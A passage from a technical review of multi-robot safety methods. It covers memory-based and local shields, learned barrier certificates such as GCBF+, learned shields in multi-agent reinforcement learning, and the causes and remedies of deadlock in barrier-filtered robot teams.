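Melcer and colleagues explain their method's failures by citing the undecidability results. But the shields they search for store only a fixed number of observations, so there are finitely many of them, and a computer could in principle check them all. The practical obstacle is how many there are. A failed search also doesn't prove that no safe shields exist. A longer memory might help, or a stricter shield might keep the agents out of the states they can't tell apart.

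### Crossing a room with a flashlight

The easier of two new tests used the same four maps, but agents could see each other only up to two cells away. Even the simple version of the method found a shield. Agents that can't see each other are too far apart to collide in the next step, so all the states that look alike to them allow the same actions. With random starting positions, the shielded agents had no collisions, but on three of the four maps the average reward was negative with every kind of shield and without one.

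The harder test put two agents in a dark room where they could see only adjacent cells and had to move at every step. Each had a flashlight that could reveal the other agent up to five cells away, but it worked for one step and then needed several steps to recharge. Only the SAT version found shields in this test. The table shows average rewards from random starting positions. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and later rewards counted for less.

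| Room | Recharge time | Split shields, no memory | Split shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10 | 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10 | 4 steps | −171.7 | −55.1 | 38.9 | 49.8 (6.4) |

The shields prevented every violation, but how much reward the agents lost depended on how often they could see each other. An agent that remembers seeing the other one far away can move freely for a step or so. Without that memory, or with a slow flashlight, it must assume the other could be just out of sight. In the last row, even agents whose shields had memory earned a clearly negative reward, while unshielded agents did fairly well but committed a few violations.

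More memory helped but required much more computation. In the small room with the slowest flashlight, a second step of memory raised the reward from 30.0 to 62.9 and increased the time needed to split the shield from 3 seconds to 273. The SAT problem had about 26 million variables for two agents in a room of 36 cells.

### Keeping track of what is still possible

An agent can keep a set of all the joint states that are still possible, instead of storing its last few observations. After each step, it works out which states could have followed and discards those that contradict its new observation. This lets it use information from any number of earlier steps. Yang and Yoshida (2026) build individual shields on this principle in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

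The designer first writes a *shield process*, which specifies the sets of joint states the team may enter next and can branch on the current state. A program turns this into a global shield, which gives each agent a list of actions for every situation, so that any combination of choices from the lists for that situation is safe. The program then derives a *local shield* for each agent. This shield tracks every global-shield situation consistent with the agent's observations, and allows only actions that are on the agent's list in all of them.

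Yang and Yoshida illustrate the method with "blind agents", which get the same observation at every step. Such agents can still avoid each other, for example at a small crossing made of a central cell with one cell on each side. Agent A has to get from the left cell to the right cell, and agent B from the top cell to the bottom cell.

A shield without memory has to give a blind agent the same list of allowed actions at every step. For both agents to reach their goals, A's list must include "right" and B's must include "down". But then both could enter the central cell at the first step. A shield without memory can therefore keep the agents safe only if at least one of them never reaches its goal.

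A shield process can prescribe a sequence of joint positions instead:

| Step | A's only allowed action | B's only allowed action | Positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Stay | A in the centre, B at the top |
| 2 | Right | Down | A on the right, B in the centre |
| 3 | Stay | Down | A on the right, B at the bottom |

Each agent knows where both started and how many steps have passed, so it knows where the other is without seeing it. Yang and Yoshida's example also uses a three-step plan, on a different small grid. They checked it with PRISM, which computes how likely events are in probabilistic models, and found zero probability of a collision or of a shield having no action available.

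The plan replaces communication only while the agents keep to its timing. If A's wheels slip at step 1 and A stays on the left, both agents enter the central cell at step 2. A designer can include such slips in the model, but this adds possible states, and the shield must account for all of them.

### What a collision count leaves out

A *shield failure* occurs when a local shield can't offer its agent any action that is guaranteed to be safe. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it is in a state where it must stay or one where it must move out of the way. No action is allowed in both states, so its shield fails. A real robot must still do something when this happens, and the shield no longer guarantees that it is safe, although the failure is not itself a collision.

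Yang and Yoshida compared two shield processes on small grids with randomly placed obstacles. The cautious one only requires the team to move from one safe state to another, without distinguishing between situations. The flexible one has a separate branch for each combination of observations the agents may receive, so it can allow more actions. The agents chose at random from their allowed actions. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. The viewing radius is how many cells away an agent can see.

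| Agents | Viewing radius | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 0.727 | 0.000 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 0 | Cautious | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0 | Flexible | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 1 | Cautious | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 1 | Flexible | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.906 |
| 3 | – | None | 0.969 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1 | Cautious | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
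| 3 | 1 | Flexible | 0.000 | 0.414 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 2 | Cautious | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 2 | Flexible | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.533 |

Neither shield allowed any collisions, but the cautious shield prevented them mostly by making the agents stay where they were. With three agents, fewer than 1% of its runs ended with every agent at its target. Without a shield, all three agents reached their targets in 3.1% of runs, but they collided in nearly all the others.

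The flexible shield lets the agents move, so they can reach situations where they don't know enough to continue safely. With three agents and a viewing radius of 1, its failure rate was 0.414. Increasing the radius to 2 reduced this to 0.022 and doubled the share of successful runs. However, a radius of 2 covers a large part of such a small grid, so the agents came much closer to seeing the same things.

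Yang and Yoshida also tested policies that had learned to reach their targets, using two agents on a 3 × 3 grid. Under the overly cautious shield, these policies did only slightly better than random choice. The flexible shield gave the highest success rates, whether the agents trained with it or received it only after training, and there were no collisions or shield failures in that setting.

These tests define a collision more narrowly than those of Melcer and colleagues. Two agents collide only if they end a step in the same cell, so neighbours may swap places by passing through each other. The method may also be hard to scale, because the number of sets a local shield might have to track can grow exponentially with the number of situations in the global shield.

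## Can learning supply the filter, or remove the need for it?

The filters described so far need an engineer to supply a barrier function, a backup manoeuvre or a discrete model. Writing a valid barrier function by hand is especially hard for a drone. A drone has to tilt before it can brake, and its controller often sets only how fast it tilts. Its stopping distance therefore depends on its speed and current angle, and a barrier function for two drones has to account for the speed and angle of each. With several neighbours, the pairwise conditions can also conflict.

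In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the barrier function. They call their method the first to learn a team's controllers and barrier functions together. They also wanted a faster method. They estimate that an earlier hand-written filter, which predicts a backup manoeuvre at every step, would take more than 70 hours to simulate 7,000 steps with 32 drones, while their networks took about 200 seconds. This advantage has probably shrunk, since Xu and colleagues' braking prediction for cars takes only milliseconds.

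### How to train a barrier function

The network takes a robot's own state and the states of its neighbours, and outputs a single number, h. Training pushes h towards three conditions:

- h is at least zero in safe starting states.
- h is negative in states where the robot is too close to another.
- Wherever h is at least zero, the robots' motion satisfies the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh.

Each sampled state that breaks a condition, or meets it by less than a margin of 0.01, adds a penalty. For example, a safe sample with h = 0.3 adds nothing, but one with h = −0.2 adds 0.21. A dangerous sample with h = 0.05 adds 0.06. The sum of the penalties is the *loss*, and the goal of training is to reduce it to zero.

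The barrier condition depends on how the robots move, so training adjusts the controller and the barrier function h together. The program estimates dh/dt from the change in h from one time step to the next, which includes the effect of the neighbours' motion. The result therefore depends on the neighbours using the same controller. A further penalty keeps the actions close to those of a simple goal-seeking controller, because otherwise the robots could satisfy the barrier condition by never moving.

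Qin and colleagues collected the samples by running the robots' current controllers with 5% random actions mixed in, then updated both networks and repeated the process until the loss settled. At run time, the learned h also works as a filter. If the controller's action breaks the barrier condition, the robot adjusts the action in small steps to reduce the violation. Unlike a quadratic program with hard constraints, this search can run out of steps before it finds an action that satisfies the condition.

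### Reusing one network in larger teams

An ordinary network takes an input of fixed length, but the number of neighbours changes as robots move. Qin and colleagues solved this by computing the same features for each neighbour and keeping only the largest value of each feature. If two neighbours have the features (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), the combined list is (0.7, 0.9), whatever order the neighbours come in. A third neighbour with (0.5, 0.3) would not change it. The rest of the network always receives a list of the same length, so the network can run in a team of any size.

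Qin and colleagues trained their networks with eight drones and copied them to as many as 1,024. Their *safety rate* is the average share of time a drone spends at a safe distance from the others. In a simulated maze with 1,024 drones, it was 99.56% with the run-time correction and 97.41% without. On average, four or five drones were too close to another at any moment with the correction, and about 27 without it. With eight drones, the rate was 99.99% either way.

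### Graph control barrier functions

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, identify two weaknesses in this design. The network does not distinguish robots that will help avoid a collision from obstacles that will not. It also does not properly account for neighbours entering or leaving range. A new neighbour changes the network's input abruptly, so h can jump even if no robot has moved dangerously, which makes the estimate of dh/dt wrong.

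A *graph CBF* takes as input a graph whose nodes are the robots and the points where their laser scanners hit obstacles. Each node is labelled as a robot or an obstacle point. An edge connects a robot to everything within its sensing range and carries the relative position and, if needed, the relative velocity. For each edge, a neural network computes a list of features and a weight, and h depends on the weighted average of the features. If a neighbour's weight fades to zero as it approaches the limit of the sensing range, h does not jump when the neighbour enters or leaves.

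Zhang and colleagues prove that one valid graph CBF can keep a team of any size safe. An earlier version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023), proved safety only for a fixed number of robots. The newer proof works because h depends only on what is in range, and only a limited number of robots can fit into that range without colliding.

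However, the proof assumes that the barrier condition holds in every possible arrangement of robots, including crowded ones. It also assumes that distant neighbours have exactly no influence. Zhang and colleagues saw the weights approach zero in sampled runs, but their formula never makes them exactly zero.

### Labels that look ahead

Training also requires a way to label which states are safe. A simple rule would label every collision-free state as safe, including the state of the earlier robot that was too close to a wall to stop, but no valid barrier function can be positive in such a state.

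GCBF+ labels sampled states by simulating the current learned controller from each one, usually for 32 steps. It labels a state safe if the simulation produces no collision, and unsafe if the robot is already in collision at that state. States that lead to a collision only later in the simulation get no label, because a better controller might have avoided it.

In tests with robots that control their acceleration, a look-ahead of 4 steps lowered the safety rate. Results hardly changed between 8 and 32 steps. With 64 steps, no robot collided, but training took longer to converge and 2% of the robots missed their goals. Even a correct label only shows that the current controller avoids a collision within the look-ahead period.

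The loss has the same three parts as before, plus a penalty that trains the controller to make progress. The 2023 version trained the controller to match the nominal action, which may be unsafe, so safety and progress could conflict. GCBF+ instead solves the central quadratic program with the current learned h and trains the controller to match the resulting safe action, so both penalties can reach zero together.

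After training, each robot runs only its own network, which adds a correction to the nominal action. The network acts as a filter, but nothing checks the corrected action against the barrier condition.

### Results with up to 1,024 robots

Zhang and colleagues trained on eight robots and eight obstacles, which took about three hours on a desktop computer. Their safety rate is the share of robots that never collide during a run of 4,096 steps, which is a stricter measure than Qin and colleagues use. The *success rate* is the share that never collide and also reach their goals.

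GCBF+ had a success rate above 98% with 128 obstacles and either 256 or 1,024 robots. With 1,024 robots, there could be up to about 20 failures in a run. The tests were also not very crowded. Compared with training, the robots were about twice as dense in two dimensions and only about half as dense in three.

The tests without obstacles were much harder. In the densest one, a robot had about twelve others in sensing range at the start, compared with fewer than one on average in training. GCBF+ still had the highest safety rate of the methods compared, but fewer of its robots reached their goals as density increased. Zhang and colleagues suspect deadlocks, because GCBF+ relies on a nominal controller to move robots toward their goals, and that controller cannot resolve deadlocks. InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that penalises collisions, still brought nearly all robots to their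 goals, but many more of them collided on the way.

The advantage of GCBF+ was largest for robots with complicated dynamics. For a car-like robot and a small drone, its success rate was about 45 percentage points higher than InforMARL's. Its success rate in such settings was above 55%, compared with less than 10% for the 2023 version. However, at a 55% success rate, nearly half the robots either collided or did not arrive.

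The hand-written decentralised CBFs split each pair's condition in half. With a small γ they were about as safe as GCBF+, but few robots reached their goals. With a larger γ, the robots often could not brake or turn as hard as the filter required, and more of them collided. Most of these hand-written functions did not account for the robots' acceleration limits, so the results do not show that a learned barrier is better than a filter with a full braking prediction.

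GCBF+ needs a known model of the robots' motion and a nominal controller that can reach the goal. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) remove both requirements in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. Their method, DGPPO, learns a discrete-time graph CBF together with a policy that does the task, using only experience from a simulator. With the same training settings for all tasks across three simulators, it performed as well as methods that ignored safety and was as safe as the most cautious methods.

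### Why a loss of zero is not a proof

A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at the sampled states, but they can still fail between samples. For example, training may have included two robots approaching at 1 m/s and at 2 m/s, but not the combination of speed, angle and distance at which their brakes are slightly too weak to prevent a collision.

Qin and colleagues prove that if all the training runs satisfy the conditions with a margin, a new run drawn from the same distribution is likely to satisfy them too. More training runs strengthen this conclusion. But the controller influences which states the robots reach, so the distribution can change once training ends. Qin and colleagues argue that this change becomes negligible as training settles, but leave a full analysis to future work. The result also does not cover the change to a team of 1,024. They acknowledge that their method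 cannot guarantee complete safety.

Garg and colleagues also conclude, in their comparison of methods, that learned certificates in general have safety guarantees in theory but not in practice. They find that shielding methods, which include hand-written CBF filters, have guarantees both in theory and in practice.

Verifying a learned barrier requires showing that the conditions hold in every state. *Sum-of-squares programming* can do this for polynomial functions by rewriting an expression as a sum of squares, such as x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y², which cannot be negative. According to Zhang and colleagues, the computation grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. Standard neural networks are not polynomials, so they need a different method.

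A program can instead divide the state space into small boxes and calculate bounds on the network's output in each one. With three state variables and ten intervals for each, there are 1,000 boxes. Each of Qin and colleagues' drones has eight state variables, and two drones have 13 if only their relative position matters, which gives ten trillion boxes. Each further drone adds eight variables. Larger boxes may be enough in easy regions, but exhaustive checks are realistic only for a few variables, far fewer than the simulations involve.

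If every robot uses the same network, the program only has to check one robot's surroundings instead of the whole team. But dh/dt depends on how the neighbours move, and they react to neighbours of their own, so the check has to include robots up to two sensing ranges away. Garg et al. list high dimensions, changing neighbours, and communication delays and errors as the main challenges in verifying teams. Qin et al. and Zhang et al. evaluated their networks by measuring safety in simulation, which can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none.

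### Learning a shield from collisions

In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) train a shield without a model or a safety specification. The only safety information the agents get is a signal when a joint action has broken the safety rules.

Each agent i has a network that gives every one of its actions a score F_i between 0 and 1, and the shield allows actions that score above 0.5. To train these networks, the method combines the scores into a prediction of whether the joint action is safe:

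F = max(D, smallest individual score).

D is the output of another network, which takes the whole joint action into account.

At the doorway from the previous section, it is unsafe for both agents to go, so training pushes F for that joint action towards zero. F is never smaller than the smallest individual score, so at least one agent's score for "go" must also fall towards zero. If that agent is A, it is still safe for A to go while B waits, and D can account for this while A's score stays low. Without a further penalty, D could account for every safe joint action and leave each agent with a single allowed action. Training therefore lowers D wherever the individual scores already predict safety.

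The method also divides each agent's scores by the highest one, so at least one action always scores 1 and the list of allowed actions is never empty. An action on the list may still be unsafe. Melcer and colleagues prove that every combination of allowed actions is safe if the networks learn the safety rule correctly, but they do not prove that the networks will learn it correctly.

The tests used two agents on a grid map and in two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with ten training runs for each. The number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero as training progressed. On the grid, unshielded agents first learned to collide immediately, because this ended the episode and avoided the small penalty for each further step. The shield learned to block these collisions, and the agents then found their goals. In the kitchens, shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded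 ones, while a heavy penalty for collisions made agents avoid moving.

A shield that changes during training can also disrupt the policy. In experiments by Melcer and colleagues, the policy had sometimes made one action about 10²⁰⁰ times more likely than the next best before the shield blocked it. The sudden switch caused numerical errors, so the researchers limited how far apart the probabilities could grow.

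The shield can learn to prevent collisions only after the agents have collided during training, so this method suits simulators better than real robots. It also requires that every agent can observe the full state and that a safe action exists in every state. Robots with momentum often do not meet the second requirement.

### Training a policy to run without a filter

In Gadipudi and colleagues' method, a central CBF filter corrects the robots' actions throughout training. Each robot then runs without the filter, using a policy that relies only on what it senses nearby. As described earlier, simply removing the filter fails because the policy has learned to overvalue unsafe proposals and has seen few near-collisions.

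The method addresses each problem separately. It avoids overvaluing unsafe proposals by using *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which estimates values only for actions the robots carried out. The policy learns to imitate these filtered actions, especially those that turned out better than expected.

The missing near-collisions are supplied by generating states in which robots are close to, and moving towards, an obstacle, a wall or one another. The filter calculates a safe action for each state, and the policy learns to reproduce it. This step, called *distillation*, causes no collisions because no robot has to enter these states.

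The table shows how much each part contributes. Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies for three robots with momentum among four obstacles, then tested the policies without a filter. They also ran the policies unchanged in teams of 16 robots with two obstacles. SAC is soft actor-critic, the algorithm that produced the 98% collision rate reported earlier.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
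|---|---|---|---|
| IQL and distillation | 0.0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL only | 8.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC only | 98.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Distillation made the largest difference, especially in the team of 16 robots. Learning from reward helped more robots reach their goals but also increased collisions in that team. Doubling the weight on distillation cut the team's collisions to 1.3%, while reducing it to a fifth of its original value raised them to 36%. With three robots, none of these settings led to a collision.

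The main tests with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. A third of these episodes had only one robot, and none had more than three. Each of the six settings had 300 episodes, so a true collision rate of up to about 1% in any one of them is still plausible. With random starting points and goals, robots using a policy trained on three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but collided in 3.3% of episodes with twenty.

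### Which guarantee is lost?

Without a running filter, safety depends on how closely the learned policy satisfies the barrier condition. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small errors do not build up over time for robots that control their velocity directly.

Suppose γ is 3 per second and h reaches zero when the robots are still 0.2 m from touching. The policy lets h fall faster than the barrier condition allows, but by at most 0.3 m/s. If h drops to −0.1 m, the condition requires it to rise at 0.3 m/s or more. The policy falls short by at most 0.3 m/s, so h stops falling while the robots are still 0.1 m from touching.

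The difficulty is showing that the error stays this small in every state the robots reach. Gadipudi and colleagues use the average squared error on the training states to bound the probability of a collision. They assume that the deployed robots do not enter difficult states much more often than those states were sampled in training.

The bound is loose. In a test with five robots, the typical error was about 0.05 m/s. Even if the deployed robots visit the same states as in training, this gives a bound of about 0.7% per step for each pair. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, this adds up to more than 100%, so the bound doesn't limit the pair's probability of colliding. The measured collision rate was much lower, at 0.7% of episodes.

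For robots with momentum, the finite time step adds a term to the bound, and this term can use up most of the safety margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on measurements for these robots, including the drones they flew. Their filter has no discrete-time guarantee for such robots during training either, although they recorded no collisions.

Local sensing also prevents the policy from copying the central filter exactly, because the filter's correction for one robot depends on what its neighbour's controller proposes, which the robot cannot sense. But safety does not require an exact copy. In the example, the pair still cannot collide if each robot violates its half of the barrier condition by less than 0.3 m/s.

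The main practical argument for removing the filter is computing time. The policy takes 0.6 ms per robot for any team size, far less than the central filter takes for twenty robots. But a decentralised filter with fixed shares also avoids the central computation, and Gadipudi and colleagues did not include one in this comparison. Each robot can already calculate from its own sensors how much its action violates its half of the condition. The researchers plan to monitor this violation to decide where the policy needs more training. A robot could also use it to correct the action immediately, which would amount to running a decentralised filter again.

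## Why do safe robots get stuck, and what gets them moving again?

If a robot's nominal controller keeps sending commands to drive straight at another robot, the closest safe action can be to stand still. Nothing has changed by the next step, so the filter outputs the same action.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, worked out from the filter's own equations when this happens. Their robots set their velocities directly and use the equal split. Each nominal controller proposes to drive towards the goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. Robot i's filter solves

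minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to (p_j − p_i)·u ≤ γh_ij/4 for every other robot j.

The constraint is robot i's half of the barrier condition, rearranged. Here h_ij is the barrier function h for robots i and j.

### Pull and push

Every quadratic program of this kind has *optimality conditions*, a set of equations and inequalities that its solution must satisfy. Here they give the filtered velocity as

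u* = u_nom + ½ Σ μ_j (p_i − p_j).

Each μ_j is the non-negative multiplier of one constraint. It can be positive only if the constraint is *active*, meaning the robot's velocity is at the limit the constraint allows. The vector p_i − p_j points from robot j to robot i, so each active constraint pushes robot i directly away from one neighbour. The filtered velocity is the sum of these pushes and the controller's pull towards the goal.

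Robot i is in deadlock if u* is zero and u_nom is not. The pushes then cancel the pull exactly, so at least one multiplier must be positive. If robot j's multiplier is positive, the constraint for j is active, which means its two sides are equal. The left side is zero because robot i isn't moving, so γh_ij/4 is also zero. The two robots are therefore exactly D apart, and deadlock occurs on the boundary of the safe set.

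Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, had already obtained the same result for robots that control their acceleration and have limited braking power.

### Two robots meeting head on

In the earlier equal-split example, two robots 2 m apart may each approach the other at up to 0.375 m/s. If both propose 0.8 m/s, both constraints are active and h falls as fast as the barrier condition permits, starting at 3 and reaching 3e^(−t) after t seconds. After five seconds the robots are 1.01 m apart and each is moving at about 5 mm/s. At the 1 m limit, the filter's correction of 0.8 m/s cancels each robot's proposed 0.8 m/s, so neither moves.

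Grover and colleagues prove that two robots always get stuck when they start on the line through their goals and each has to get past the other. Giving one robot a more aggressive controller changes when its constraint becomes active, but the robots still get stuck. Each robot's pull towards its goal and push away from the other robot act along the same line, so neither ever gets the sideways velocity it needs to go around the other.

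A central filter doesn't solve this. If the robots are 1 m apart and propose 0.8 and 0.2 m/s, the smallest joint correction subtracts 0.5 m/s from each. The first robot then drives forward at 0.3 m/s while the second backs away at the same speed. As the first robot gets closer to its goal, its proposed speed falls, while the second robot's rises. If their controllers respond equally strongly to distance, the robots stop when both are equally far from their goals.

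### When a small disturbance is enough

Real robots are never perfectly in line, so their behaviour near a deadlock matters. Suppose the two goals are 4 m apart and each robot's controller proposes a speed of 0.2 per second times the robot's distance from its goal. In a symmetric deadlock, each robot is 2.5 m from its goal, so its controller proposes 0.5 m/s.

If one robot shifts 1 mm sideways, the line between the centres tilts slightly. The pushes act along this line and no longer cancel the pulls completely, so the remainder slides the robots around each other. For small offsets, the offset grows at a rate of

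0.2 × (distance between the goals)/D = 0.8 per second.

The 1 mm grows to 10 cm in about six seconds, and the robots pass. This resting point is called an *unstable saddle*. It attracts robots that are exactly on the line and repels all others. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) credits Jankovic, Santillo and Wang (2024) with identifying two-robot deadlock as an unstable saddle for robots without limits on their actions.

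In experiments by Grover and colleagues, two wheeled robots got stuck only if their headings were perfectly aligned at the start. Sensor noise made this alignment hard to achieve with real Khepera robots, so the researchers placed them in a deadlock by hand.

Other deadlocks attract robots from every direction. If a long flat wall stands between a robot and its goal, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the wall. The rest carries the robot along the wall to the point nearest the goal, where it stops. If something pushes the robot to one side, it slides back. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada showed in 2020 that barrier programs can create unwanted resting points that attract nearby states. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work.

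### Three robots can trap one another

Three robots can produce an attracting deadlock without any wall. Grover and colleagues place them at the corners of an equilateral triangle and send each to the opposite side. With identical controllers, the robots stay in a triangle as it shrinks, and all their constraints become active at the same moment. They stop when every pair is D apart.

Each robot is now at the safety limit with two neighbours, whose directions are 60° apart, and its goal lies midway between them. The filter's corrections away from the two neighbours can together cancel any proposed velocity that points between them, so the proposal can turn by up to 30° to either side without moving the robot. If the controller proposes 0.8 m/s towards the goal, a random sideways nudge of 0.1 m/s turns the proposal by only 7°, and the filter still returns zero. The nudge would have to exceed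 0.46 m/s to get the robot moving.

Robots that start near this arrangement also end up in it. If the gaps are slightly larger than D, all the constraints are still active, so every gap shrinks to D and the robots stop. This would explain why the three Kheperas, unlike the pair, got stuck without staging and needed someone to intervene.

Three robots can also get stuck in a chain, with the middle one at the minimum safe distance from both others. Grover and colleagues never saw this in simulations or experiments, probably because each end robot has only one neighbour in its way and slides off it after even a slight disturbance, as in the two-robot case.

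The number of possible deadlocks grows quickly with the size of the team. If each pattern is defined by which numbered robots are exactly D apart, there is one pattern for two robots, four for three (the triangle and three chains) and 18 for four. A formula from Grover and colleagues gives a lower bound of ½(N + 1)(N − 1)! patterns for N robots, or almost two million for ten. Designing a separate remedy for each pattern is therefore practical only for very small teams.

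### Livelock

Robots in a *livelock* keep moving but make no lasting progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. *Velocity obstacles*, an older method of collision avoidance, is prone to similar oscillations. Both robots swerve, turn back when the way ahead looks clear, and then have to swerve again. Grover and colleagues leave livelock out of their analysis because they saw no oscillations in their simulations.

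Attempts to fix a deadlock can cause livelock, in which robots alternate between escaping and getting stuck. In later work, Wang and colleagues add small perturbations to the controller to get robots moving again, but the filter that led the robots into the deadlock then takes over and may lead them back. A perturbation applied after the filter can also break the safety condition.

A program that looks for robots with zero speed will miss a livelock. It could instead compare each robot's current distance to its goal with its distance half a minute ago, although this would also flag a robot on a necessary detour. Similarly, a proof that the robots have no unwanted resting point rules out deadlock but not livelock, because they could still circle or stop and start forever.

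### Why identical robots need a tie-break

Suppose the two agents at the earlier doorway are identical robots, and each sees exactly what the other sees. If they run the same program without randomness, they make the same decision at every step, so either both enter or both wait. One can go first only if something differs between them, such as their speeds, priorities or a random choice.

In open space, a shared rule such as "keep right" is enough, because both robots can follow it at the same time and pass each other. At the doorway both robots need the same spot, so keeping right doesn't help and one has to go first. The right-of-way in the earlier shields is one way to decide which.

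A rule that decides which of two robots goes first may fail when there are more than two. If four vehicles reach a crossing together and each must give way to the one on its right, all four wait.

### Turning around each other

Grover and colleagues use an agreed turning direction to resolve deadlocks between two or three robots. Their method has three phases:

1. The robots drive with the normal filter until their filtered velocities are almost zero although they have not reached their goals.
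2. They turn around their common centre, keeping exactly D apart, until they have swapped sides.
3. They drive to their goals using only the nominal controllers.

In the head-on case, the robots circle each other for half a turn in the second phase. Each robot's goal then lies away from the other robot, so the two no longer get closer and can't fall back into the same deadlock. The 2019 proof for robots that control acceleration assumes that the goals are more than D apart and that the controllers don't overshoot.

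The proof covers only the robots in the manoeuvre. The second and third phases contain no barrier condition for a wall or another robot passing by. The pair also needs space to turn. If each robot has a radius of 0.4 m and D is 1 m, that space is 1.8 m wide, so the method can't resolve a deadlock in a corridor narrower than that.

Grover and colleagues describe the method as decentralised, but all the robots must start turning at the same time and in the same direction. They can agree on the direction in advance. To start at the same time without exchanging messages, they would have to detect the deadlock at the same moment, which is harder with noisy sensors.

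The method brought two and three robots to their goals in simulation and in the Khepera experiments. With three robots, it resolves only deadlocks in which they form a triangle. Larger groups would also need rules for which robots turn together and around what point, and Grover and colleagues leave groups of four or more to future work.

### Changing speed before a doorway

In *Deadlock-free, safe, and decentralized multi-robot navigation in social mini-games*, Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2025) try to prevent deadlocks at doorways, hallways and intersections. Each robot plans several steps ahead under barrier conditions, treating the other robots as stationary obstacles. An additional rule changes the robots' speeds but not their paths.

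Suppose two robots of length l are each a distance d from a doorway and moving at nearly the same speed. For the first to clear the doorway before the second arrives, it must travel d + l while the second travels d, so it must move about 1 + l/d times as fast. This factor is 1.25 when the robots are four lengths away and 2 when they are one length away. Chandra and colleagues use a factor of 2 throughout.

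To detect a conflict, each robot compares the direction of the other robot with their relative velocity. If the two are within about 18° of lying on one line, the robots are likely to reach the doorway together. The rule then changes their speeds as little as possible to make one robot at least twice as fast as the other. Robots driving at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s would change to 1.16 and 0.58 m/s, so the faster robot goes first.

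The claim that this prevents deadlock depends on several assumptions:

- **The robots can reach the new speeds.** The proof puts no limits on their actions. If the faster robot's top speed is 1.0 m/s, it can't speed up to 1.16 m/s, so the other would have to slow down to 0.5 m/s.
- **They are equally far from the doorway.** A robot 5 m away at 1 m/s takes 5 seconds to arrive. A robot 2 m away at 0.5 m/s arrives after 4 seconds and, if it is 1 m long, needs another 2 seconds to clear the doorway. Their speeds already differ by a factor of two, but they still get in each other's way.
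- **Their speeds are different.** If they are exactly equal, a central auction decides the order. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not decentralised while the auction runs, but they say this rarely happens.

Nearly equal speeds may be a bigger problem in practice than exact ties. If two robots drive at 1.00 and 0.99 m/s and their sensors have a 2% error, each might measure itself as faster and speed up. The barrier conditions should still prevent a collision, but the robots could block each other at the door.

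For three robots, Chandra and colleagues found by trial that speeds of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, relative to the fastest robot, worked. The second robot is then only 1.5 times as fast as the third, less than the factor of two that their general condition requires for every pair. Three robots can be ordered in six ways and five robots in 120, so the set of speeds that the rule has to search grows quickly with the number of robots.

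They tested the method in simulation and on physical robots, including small racing cars, a wheeled Jackal and the four-legged Spot. They report that it changed the robots' speeds and paths less than the planners they compared it with, and that as many robots got through such spaces in a given time as people do when walking.

### Steering for a rotated goal

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues make a robot deviate when it gets close to a deadlock. Their program has a second constraint, which requires the robot to approach its goal at a minimum rate. The robot may break this constraint with a penalty, but it may not break the barrier condition.

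A robot that sets its velocity directly can deadlock with one neighbour only if that neighbour is exactly in the direction of the goal. The program measures how far the directions to the neighbour and the goal are from lining up, and an additional barrier function keeps this measure above zero. To do this, the program temporarily rotates the goal the robot steers for, which takes the robot around its neighbour. The rotation is about the origin of the coordinate system, so it has no effect on a goal located there.

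In the earlier method by Reis and colleagues, the extra barrier function is always on, so robots begin detours long before they need to. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues multiply this function by a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with the risk of collision, so robots head straight for their goals until they are close to others.

They prove that the resulting paths are "deadlock-free", but the proof doesn't cover every situation a real team can face. First, it excludes robots that start exactly in line, the head-on case from earlier, where the program may have no solution. As a practical fix, the robot stops and rotates its goal at a small constant rate, which amounts to an agreed turning direction.

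The proof also covers only one neighbour at a time. In the three-robot triangle, each robot's goal lies between its two neighbours and in line with neither, so the measure is above zero even though all three are stuck. The rotating goals might still free them, but the proof doesn't show this.

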